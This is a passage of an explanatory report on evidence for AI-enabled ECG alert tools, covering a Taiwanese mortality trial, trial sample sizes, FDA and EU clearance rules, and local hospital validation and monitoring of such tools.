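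Most of the overall difference in deaths was among flagged patients, which makes the finding more convincing. About 114 of them died in the AI arm and 158 in usual care. Among unflagged patients, whose physicians received no message, the death rates were nearly equal, at about 2.4% and 2.5%. If the AI arm had started with healthier patients, it would probably have had fewer deaths among unflagged patients too. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, and Topol reports in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that the effect differed significantly between flagged and unflagged patients (P = 0.026).

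The drop in cardiac deaths is less reliable. The percentages correspond to about one cardiac death with alerts and 16 without, so the true reduction could be much smaller than 93%. Deciding whether a death was cardiac also takes judgement, unlike counting deaths from any cause. Cardiac deaths account for only about a third of the difference in deaths among flagged patients, so if the alerts worked, they mostly prevented deaths from other causes.

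### Intensive care, more tests or more attention

Flagged patients in the AI arm received more intensive care than flagged patients in the usual-care arm. Topol reports that an alert typically led to a transfer to intensive care and greater awareness of the patient's risk. Chin Lin told Merschel that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most, because doctors would have given obviously ill patients intensive care anyway.

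Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, told Merschel that patients may have done better because doctors spent more time with them and ordered more tests, rather than because of anything specific in the AI's prediction.

The trial cannot separate these explanations, because the same alert led to all the extra care. Comparing patients who went to intensive care with those who did not would mislead, since doctors send the sickest patients there. The researchers acknowledge they do not know exactly how the alerts reduced deaths.

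A third arm could test whether any alert would have worked. Physicians in that arm would receive the same message about patients chosen in another way, such as by age and vital signs. Choosing patients at random would almost certainly prevent fewer deaths. If extra attention lowered anyone's risk of death by 31%, 100 alerts about randomly chosen patients, 4.3% of whom would otherwise die, would prevent 1.3 deaths. The same number of alerts about patients the model flagged, 23% of whom would otherwise die, would prevent seven. The prediction is therefore useful even if extra attention alone produces the benefit, but a simpler risk score might select patients just as well.

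Physicians had patients in both arms, so contamination, which EAGLE limited by randomising teams, could have made the measured benefit too small. The arms also shared beds, so a flagged patient who took the last intensive care bed may have left a patient in usual care without one, which would make the benefit look too large. Randomising whole hospitals would largely avoid both problems.

### What stored records would have shown

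Retrospective evaluation can measure how well a model ranks patients by their risk of death. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Serial Electrocardiograms for Prediction of All-Cause Mortality* (Tsaban, Harari and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, developed from the records of emergency and hospital patients over 50. But the records cannot show which deaths a warning would have prevented, and a model could score very well by identifying patients whom no treatment would save.

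After a hospital starts using alerts, its records become harder to interpret. In the Taiwan trial, 23% of flagged patients died in the arm without alerts and 16% died in the arm with them. Someone who later tested the model on records from the alert arm would find a lower PPV for death and might conclude that the model had become less accurate. But if the alerts caused the drop, the lower PPV would reflect deaths they had prevented.

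### How far the result carries over

Most ECG screening tools look for one disease, often in outpatients who are not acutely ill, so there are far fewer short-term deaths to prevent than in the Taiwan trial. In LOOP's usual-care arm, 2.16 people died per 100 person-years, or about 0.5% in 90 days. That is roughly an eighth of the rate in Taiwan, even though LOOP's participants were almost 14 years older on average.

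Doctors can also act faster in a hospital. A physician in the Taiwan trial could examine a flagged patient immediately and arrange intensive care. An outpatient flagged for a weak heart muscle may wait for an echocardiogram and then take drugs for years. The trial is good evidence that an ECG alert can save lives in a hospital that can respond to it, but it does not show that finding low ejection fraction or a leaking valve in a clinic would also save lives.

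Some of the same researchers ran the Taiwanese trial in which alerts increased diagnoses of low ejection fraction among inpatients. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports that 4.3% of patients in that trial died within 30 days with alerts and 4.5% without (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.17). Among flagged patients, deaths also did not differ significantly between the two groups. These results are evidence against the idea that every ECG alert saves lives, but they do not contradict the mortality trial. Treatment for a weak heart may take longer than 30 days to affect survival, and the interval includes a 16% reduction.

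Reviews from 2025 and 2026 show that the mortality result is unusual. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues found that trials of AI in cardiology reported improvements in outcomes such as death less often than in workflow, and that the gains were often modest or significant mainly in subgroups. They also note that several of the mortality trial's authors declared financial benefits from the AI system. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, published in August 2026, identifies the mortality trial as the only randomised trial in the review with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

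*Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system* (Hsieh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same trial, so it is not independent evidence that the alerts save lives. Merschel reported in 2023 that 14 military hospitals in Taiwan were already using the system. A trial by independent researchers in another health system would be much more informative than further analyses of the same patients.

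### Why trials that count deaths are so large

Few patients die during a typical trial, and a tool can prevent only some of those deaths. For a trial with two equal arms, the approximate number of patients needed in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the death rates without and with the tool. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the rates from Taiwan, the result is

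*n* = 7.84 × (0.0412 + 0.0347) / 0.007² ≈ 12,100,

or more than 24,000 patients in total. The actual trial had about 8,000 per arm. If the true death rates were 4.3% and 3.6%, a trial of that size would have only about a 62% chance of a statistically significant result. One unsuccessful repeat would therefore not refute the finding. Trials with limited power also tend to overestimate the effect when they do succeed, so the true benefit may well be smaller than 17%.

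Researchers could reduce the number of patients needed by running the model on everyone but randomising only those it flags. With death rates of 23% and 16%, they would need about 500 flagged patients per arm. At Taiwan's flag rate, they would have to screen about 11,400 people to find them, less than half the number needed when randomising everyone.

Screening outpatients is much harder to test in this way. If they died at the rate seen in LOOP and screening reduced deaths by the same proportion as in Taiwan, a 90-day trial would need about 100,000 people per arm. A trial with longer follow-up would need fewer people, but researchers would wait years for the results, and the software may have changed by then.

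### When an intermediate outcome is enough

An intermediate outcome is a step toward better health, such as a diagnosis or faster treatment. Researchers can reasonably rely on one if earlier trials have shown that the treatment works in the kind of patient the tool finds. The new trial then only has to show that more of these patients receive the treatment, or receive it sooner.

In heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, reopening the artery quickly saves heart muscle. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues describe a trial of 43,234 patients in Taiwan in which AI alerts shortened the median time from arrival in the emergency department to treatment from 96 to 82 minutes. Faster treatment is good reason to expect some benefit, even without a trial large enough to measure a difference in deaths.

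The argument is weaker for screening, which can find milder disease than the treatment trials studied. Anticoagulants were already an established treatment when LOOP began, yet the extra diagnoses led to no clear reduction in strokes. Low ejection fraction is a more promising case because effective drugs exist and an echocardiogram can confirm it directly. Thao and colleagues relied on this reasoning in their cost estimate for EAGLE, so the estimate depends on the assumption that people found by screening benefit from treatment as much as the patients in earlier studies did.

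Researchers who use an intermediate outcome also need to measure harm. If LOOP had counted only diagnoses and prescriptions, it would have looked like a clear success, and nobody would have seen the possible increase in major bleeding.

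## US clearance and local testing: what the rule requires and what a hospital must still check

A company can sell an ECG screening tool in the United States without running a trial like EAGLE or the one in Taiwan. It needs FDA clearance, but the agency accepts accuracy tests on stored recordings. A hospital that buys a cleared tool must therefore still check whether the tool works with its own machines, patients and staff.

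### The device class and its conditions

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Class II devices must meet the general rules for all devices and also special controls, which are conditions written for their type. If a product of low or moderate risk has no equivalent on the market, its maker can ask the FDA to create a new type through a De Novo request. Makers of later products can use a simpler procedure, the 510(k), in which they show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate.

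Viz.ai made a De Novo request for Viz HCM in January 2023. The FDA created a device type called cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software and numbered it 21 CFR 870.2380 in the Code of Federal Regulations. Formal publication took three years, and the online edition of the code, eCFR's *Title 21* (2026), still had no section with that number in mid-July 2026. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that the classification had applied since 3 August 2023 and that the final order, Federal Register document 2026-18612, took effect on 11 September 2026.

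The type covers software that uses non-invasive measurements from routine care to suggest that a patient may have a heart condition and needs further tests. It excludes software that detects arrhythmias, but not software that predicts them. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380*, a database page that predates EchoNext's clearance, lists 12 devices. Five look for low ejection fraction, two look for pulmonary hypertension, and one predicts the risk of atrial fibrillation.

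The FDA's 2023 decision sets these conditions:

| Condition | What the maker must provide |
|---|---|
| Realistic test data | Real-world records from patients and machines like those the tool will meet in use, independent of the training data |
| Outside sites | At least three geographically diverse sites that supplied no training data |
| Subgroups | Results by site, demographic group and ECG hardware, with enough cases to calculate confidence intervals |
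| Justified goals | Accuracy targets that the maker defends in light of the risks of follow-up testing |
| Software and hardware checks | Tests of the software in its intended system, and an account of how recording equipment affects the results |
| User study | Evidence on whether the intended users might misinterpret the output |
| Label | The test results, the expected minimum performance, and a warning not to rule out follow-up because the tool found nothing |

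The first two conditions bar a maker from testing a tool on the patients whose data trained it, or only at the hospital those patients came from. But both conditions are loosely worded. The decision sets no minimum number of patients and does not define "geographically diverse". For Viz HCM, the FDA accepted three hospitals in Boston and nearby Salem.

The subgroup condition does not specify how narrow the confidence intervals must be. In August 2026 the FDA cleared Tempus ECG-PH, which looks for pulmonary hypertension. Only 12 of the patients in its main sensitivity calculation were Asian. The tool flagged 10 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in this group runs from 51.6% to 97.9%, which is too wide to show whether the tool works as well in Asian patients as in others.

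Accuracy targets also vary. According to Innolitics' *Tempus ECG-Low EF*, Tempus's tool for low ejection fraction had to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. It reached 86% and 83% on more than 15,000 ECGs from four sites. For Tempus ECG-PH, the lower confidence limits had to exceed only 70% for sensitivity and 60% for specificity. At the 5.6% prevalence that Tempus assumes, a tool with 70% sensitivity and 60% specificity would have a PPV of 9%.

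### The case for accepting stored recordings

Stored ECGs count as real-world data, and no condition requires a maker to follow patients forward in time. The main tests of Viz HCM, EchoNext and Tempus ECG-PH were retrospective. Makers must study users, but these studies can be small; 16 people tried Viz HCM and 15 tried EchoNext. The conditions don't require evidence that doctors act on a flag or that patients do better because of it.

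The FDA justifies this approach mainly by arguing that follow-up tests carry little risk. An echocardiogram does, but a firm diagnosis of pulmonary hypertension usually requires right heart catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a tube through a vein into the heart. The label for Tempus ECG-PH therefore warns doctors not to order an invasive test solely because of its result. The FDA's argument holds for this tool only if doctors follow that warning.

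Speed is another argument for clearing these tools without a large trial. The FDA received Anumana's tool for cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein stiffens the heart, on 28 November 2025 and cleared it on 7 April 2026, a little over four months later. A trial large enough to count deaths among outpatients would take years, and patients would go without the tool in the meantime. In a similar order for radiology software, the FDA (2026) argues that class II status gives patients better access to new devices, partly by reducing the regulatory burden.

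Clearance also helps such tools reach smaller hospitals. *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG* (Hodson, 2026) describes an online marketplace that offers a cleared tool for detecting low ejection fraction to hospitals and primary care practices of any size. HeartSciences, the company behind the marketplace, says Medicare pays about $136 per assessment in 2026.

### The case against

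A single echocardiogram is harmless, but a screening tool can lead to many of them. At a prevalence of 5.6%, Tempus ECG-PH would flag about 318 of every 1,000 eligible patients, and only 49 of those would have pulmonary hypertension. Doctors would have scanned some of the other 269 anyway because of their symptoms. Scans for the rest would take up appointments that other patients may need more urgently. A test on stored recordings cannot measure this effect.

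Accuracy is also weak evidence of benefit. In TRICORDER, practices that received an AI stethoscope diagnosed no more heart failure than those that did not. Once a tool has clearance and a payment rate, its maker has less reason to pay for a trial that might also show no difference.

The payment rate also affects cost-effectiveness. The cost estimate for EAGLE assumed that the AI analysis would add $50 to each ECG. At the payment rate of $136, the cost per quality-adjusted life year rises by about $6,200 (the extra $86 divided by the estimated gain of 0.0139 quality-adjusted life years) to roughly $34,000, still well below the study's limit of $100,000.

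A hospital also cannot assume from a finding of substantial equivalence that a newer tool is as accurate as its predicate. The FDA asks whether the two products have the same intended use and whether their differences raise new questions of safety, but it does not require the maker to run both on the same patients. The two products can be quite different. EchoNext has seven flags, while its predicate, Viz HCM, has one flag for one rare disease. The predicate for Tempus ECG-PH was a system that records from its own set of leads.

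The FDA's approach is easier to defend for a tool that works as a safety net, flags few people and leads first to a harmless test than for one that flags nearly a third of the people whose ECGs it reads.

### How the approved population limits the evidence

Each clearance names the patients for whom doctors may use the tool. Three clearances from 2026 define them very differently:

| | Anumana's pulmonary hypertension tool | EchoNext | Tempus ECG-PH |
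|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | March | June | August |
| Approved for | Adults with breathlessness | Adults without a pacemaker | People aged 40 or over with breathlessness, fatigue, chest pain or swelling, and no known pulmonary hypertension |
| Stored records tested | 21,066 from five health systems | 102,219 from four health systems | 1,016 from three sites |
| Share with the disease in the test | 48% | 35% | 74% |
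| Sensitivity | 73.0% | 73.7% | 87.9% |
| Specificity | 74.4% | 75.2% | 71.5% |
| PPV, and the prevalence behind it | 11.5% at 4.36% | 61.6% at 34.8% | 15.5% at 5.6% |

EchoNext is cleared for a far wider population than it was tested on. Doctors may use it on almost any adult, but every patient in the test had an echocardiogram within 30 days of the ECG. The two pulmonary hypertension tools have narrower clearances, so their intended patients are more like those tested. But every patient in those tests had an echocardiogram or a catheterisation, and many breathless people have had neither.

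The clearance for Tempus ECG-PH covers a mean pulmonary artery pressure above 20 mmHg, but the headline sensitivity of 87.9% is based only on patients at 25 mmHg or above, or with a clearly abnormal echocardiogram. The FDA's summary also gives a sensitivity of 82.7% with the milder cases included. By subtraction, the tool flagged 74 of the 129 milder cases (57%).

The test also left out some of the hardest patients to classify. An echocardiogram estimates lung pressure from the speed of blood leaking back through a valve. Patients without a catheter measurement counted as having the disease if that speed was above 3.4 metres a second. They could count as healthy only if it was 2.8 or less and they had a normally working left ventricle, which many breathless patients do not have. Patients with speeds between the two were left out. Specificity was 72.9% in patients who counted as healthy by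 echocardiogram but 65.2% in those whose normal pressure a catheter had confirmed. The published percentage and interval imply that the catheter group had only 46 patients, so the gap could be due to chance. However, Anumana's much larger test had a similar gap, with 75.8% by echocardiogram and 67.3% by catheter.

The FDA's summary of Anumana's tool gives a PPV of 11.5% for breathless adults in general and 28.7% for the "validation study". But the same document reports 7,328 correct flags and 2,828 false alarms in the study sample, which is a PPV of 72%. A PPV of 28.7% fits a prevalence of about 12%, perhaps the prevalence before the researchers added extra cases. A hospital that reads only the summary's first table could expect more than twice as many correct flags as it will get.

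A hospital also has to make sure itself that the software is used only on the approved population. Tempus ECG-PH rejects patients under 40, but its required inputs do not include symptoms or earlier diagnoses. A hospital could therefore run it on every ECG from patients aged 40 or older without seeing an error message. Hodson (2026) gives the prevalence of pulmonary hypertension in the whole population as roughly 1%. At that prevalence, the PPV would be 3%, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

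### European requirements

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, places software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher. A notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices, must therefore review it. Makers need clinical evidence, but the regulation does not require a randomised trial of patient outcomes for every such tool. Makers must also have a plan for collecting data on the device in use and keep its clinical evaluation up to date, which is more than the US conditions require after release. Class IIa devices with certificates under the older rules can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if they meet certain conditions.

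The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including rules on training data and human oversight. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### Checking machines and past results

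A hospital can start by running a few months of its stored ECGs through the software to see how many it rejects. Tempus ECG-PH accepts only ECGs recorded at 500 measurements a second on listed machines, with gel electrodes and with filters inside set limits. The hospital should count rejections separately for each ward and patient group, since the low ejection fraction device rejected under 1% of ECGs at one hospital and 32% at another.

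The same run gives the number of flags to expect. Staff can then look up flagged patients who have already had the reference test, though doctors chose those patients for testing and their results may not apply to the rest. To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d*, a hospital needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

patients. For a PPV of about 15% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 196 flagged patients, which a large hospital could manage. For a sensitivity of 85% and the same margin, it is also 196, but now all of them must have the disease. At a prevalence of 5.6%, finding that many would mean giving the reference test to about 3,500 people. Few hospitals can do this, so they will have to rely on the maker's studies for sensitivity and check the PPV themselves.

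### A silent trial in Brazil

A silent trial can show whether recordings will reach the software promptly and in the right format, which a test on stored ECGs cannot. The conference abstract *AI‐ECG for Normal ECG Detection in a Large‐Scale Telehealth Network* (Ribeiro, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent trial that a Brazilian team ran after a retrospective evaluation.

The Telehealth Network of Minas Gerais reads about 7,000 ECGs a day for Brazil's public health system. Most of them are normal, so a model that reliably identified normal ECGs could save cardiologists a lot of work. The team developed a neural network with 2,933,600 ECGs that the service's cardiologists had labelled, and tested it twice:

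| | Stored ECGs | Live workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ECGs | 8,933 | 10,369 |
| Cardiologists' readings | At least two that agreed | Made without seeing the model's output |
| AUROC | 0.933 | 0.918 |

Performance dropped only slightly, and part of the drop may have come from the choice of stored ECGs, because recordings on which cardiologists agree are probably easier for a model too. Hiding the model's output from the cardiologists was important because seeing it might have swayed them towards the model's answer and made the model look more accurate.

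The team also tested two thresholds. They chose the first to achieve a PPV of at least 95%, where a "positive" is an ECG that the model classifies as normal, and it reached 96.8%. They chose the second to maximize the F1 score, which reached 0.483. The abstract gives a single value for each threshold and describes the overall results as stable in both phases.

At the first threshold, about 32 of every 1,000 ECGs that the model called normal were abnormal. The abstract does not describe the abnormalities it missed, although missing a heart attack is far more serious than missing a harmless variation. If cardiologists stopped reading the ECGs that the model called normal, nobody would be likely to notice these mistakes.

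The best F1 score of 0.483 is puzzling because a program that called every ECG normal would score at least 0.667 if at least half the ECGs were normal. A best score this low is possible only if fewer than a third of the tested ECGs were normal, or if the score measures something other than detection of normal ECGs. If it does refer to normal ECGs in the same data, the high-PPV threshold can have found at most about a third of them, because the F1 score at that threshold cannot exceed the best one. The abstract does not give the sensitivity at that threshold, so how much work the model would save is unknown.

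The service's cardiologists were already reading the ECGs in this silent trial, and their reading is a reasonable reference standard for a normal ECG. Trials of tools for hidden disease lack this advantage. In a silent trial of a tool for low ejection fraction, most patients would have no echocardiogram, so the hospital would need extra scans to learn how many flags were correct. It would also have to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output suggested a serious, treatable disease.

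### Thresholds, capacity and stopping rules

A hospital usually cannot change the threshold of a cleared tool. Tempus ECG-PH, for instance, converts its score into "detected" or "not detected" and returns only that result. The hospital therefore uses local testing to decide whether the maker's threshold gives an acceptable number of flags and an acceptable PPV. If it does not, the hospital can limit the tool to a clinic where the disease is more common, choose another product or do without one.

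The number of flags a hospital can accept depends on how many follow-up tests it can perform. If a clinic saw 100 eligible patients a week, Tempus ECG-PH would flag about 32 of them. If half of those would have had an echocardiogram anyway, the tool would add 16 scans a week. If the clinic had room for only ten more, its waiting list would grow by six patients a week, or about 300 a year, and patients the tool had not flagged would also wait longer.

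Individual doctors can bypass a hospital's testing and planning. NewYork-Presbyterian reports that clinicians can submit an ECG to EchoNext through OpenEvidence, an online medical information service. EchoNext may then flag a patient at a hospital that has never tested the tool or set aside scans for the patients it flags.

Hospitals also need rules for stopping the tool, with numerical thresholds set before it goes live. If a hospital expects a PPV of 15%, it could review the first 100 flagged patients and pause the tool if seven or fewer have the disease. If the true PPV is 15%, this rule would pause the tool by chance only about 1% of the time. But if the true PPV were half as high, the rule would catch the problem only 52% of the time, so the hospital should repeat the check on later patients even if the tool passes the first time. Other problems, such as results that appear in the wrong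 patient's record, call for an immediate stop. One named person should have the authority to switch the tool off.

### Monitoring after release

The special controls for this type of device do not require makers to track its accuracy after release. General FDA rules require them to report adverse events, but that system is poorly suited to missed diagnoses. If the tool fails to flag a patient whose disease is diagnosed two years later, the doctor may have no reason to connect the diagnosis to the earlier result.

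The software can also change after a hospital has tested it. The FDA approved update plans for both pulmonary hypertension tools, so their makers can release certain new versions without another clearance. Tempus may retrain its model and add ECG machines, but the model cannot keep learning while in use, and the plan includes rules for keeping the test data separate. Anumana will check each new version in a retrospective study in which at least 10% of the data are new. Up to 90% can therefore be reused from tests of earlier versions, and repeatedly choosing between versions using the same patients tends to make results look too good. A hospital should repeat its own checks after each update.

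Even if the software stays the same, using it changes the records that a hospital would use to monitor it. Suppose Tempus ECG-PH reads ECGs from 1,000 eligible patients, 56 of whom have pulmonary hypertension. It flags 49 of them and raises 269 false alarms, and doctors scan everyone it flagged. A year later the same patients return. The 49 now have a diagnosis, so they are no longer eligible. The seven missed cases remain, and five more people have developed the disease. If most ECGs have changed little, the tool might miss the same seven, flag four of the five new cases and repeat its 269 false alarms:

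| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed cases | 56 | 12 |
| Cases flagged | 49 | 4 |
| False alarms | 269 | 269 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 33% |
| PPV | 15% | 1.5% |

The tool reads each ECG exactly as before, but it would seem to have failed because it has already found most of the cases it can find.

Treatment can distort the figures further. If a doctor responds to a low ejection fraction flag by starting heart failure drugs, the patient's heart may recover before the echocardiogram, and the hospital would count a correct flag as a false alarm. Alerts that prevent deaths, as those in the Taiwan trial probably did, would also be counted as false alarms. If the maker retrains its model on such records, it would teach later versions to classify similar ECGs as healthy.

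The share of unreadable ECGs and the number of flags from each machine are less vulnerable measures because they do not depend on a diagnosis. A sudden change in either can reveal a new filter setting or a faulty data connection within days. To monitor accuracy, a hospital can use the first scan after each flag, note whether treatment had already begun, and scan a random sample of unflagged patients.

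A hospital would get the cleanest comparison by hiding a random share of the flags, but this withholds a warning that might help someone. Randomizing is easier to justify when a hospital has more flagged patients than it can scan promptly. Some must wait anyway, so the hospital can draw lots among equally urgent patients and compare those scanned early with those scanned later.
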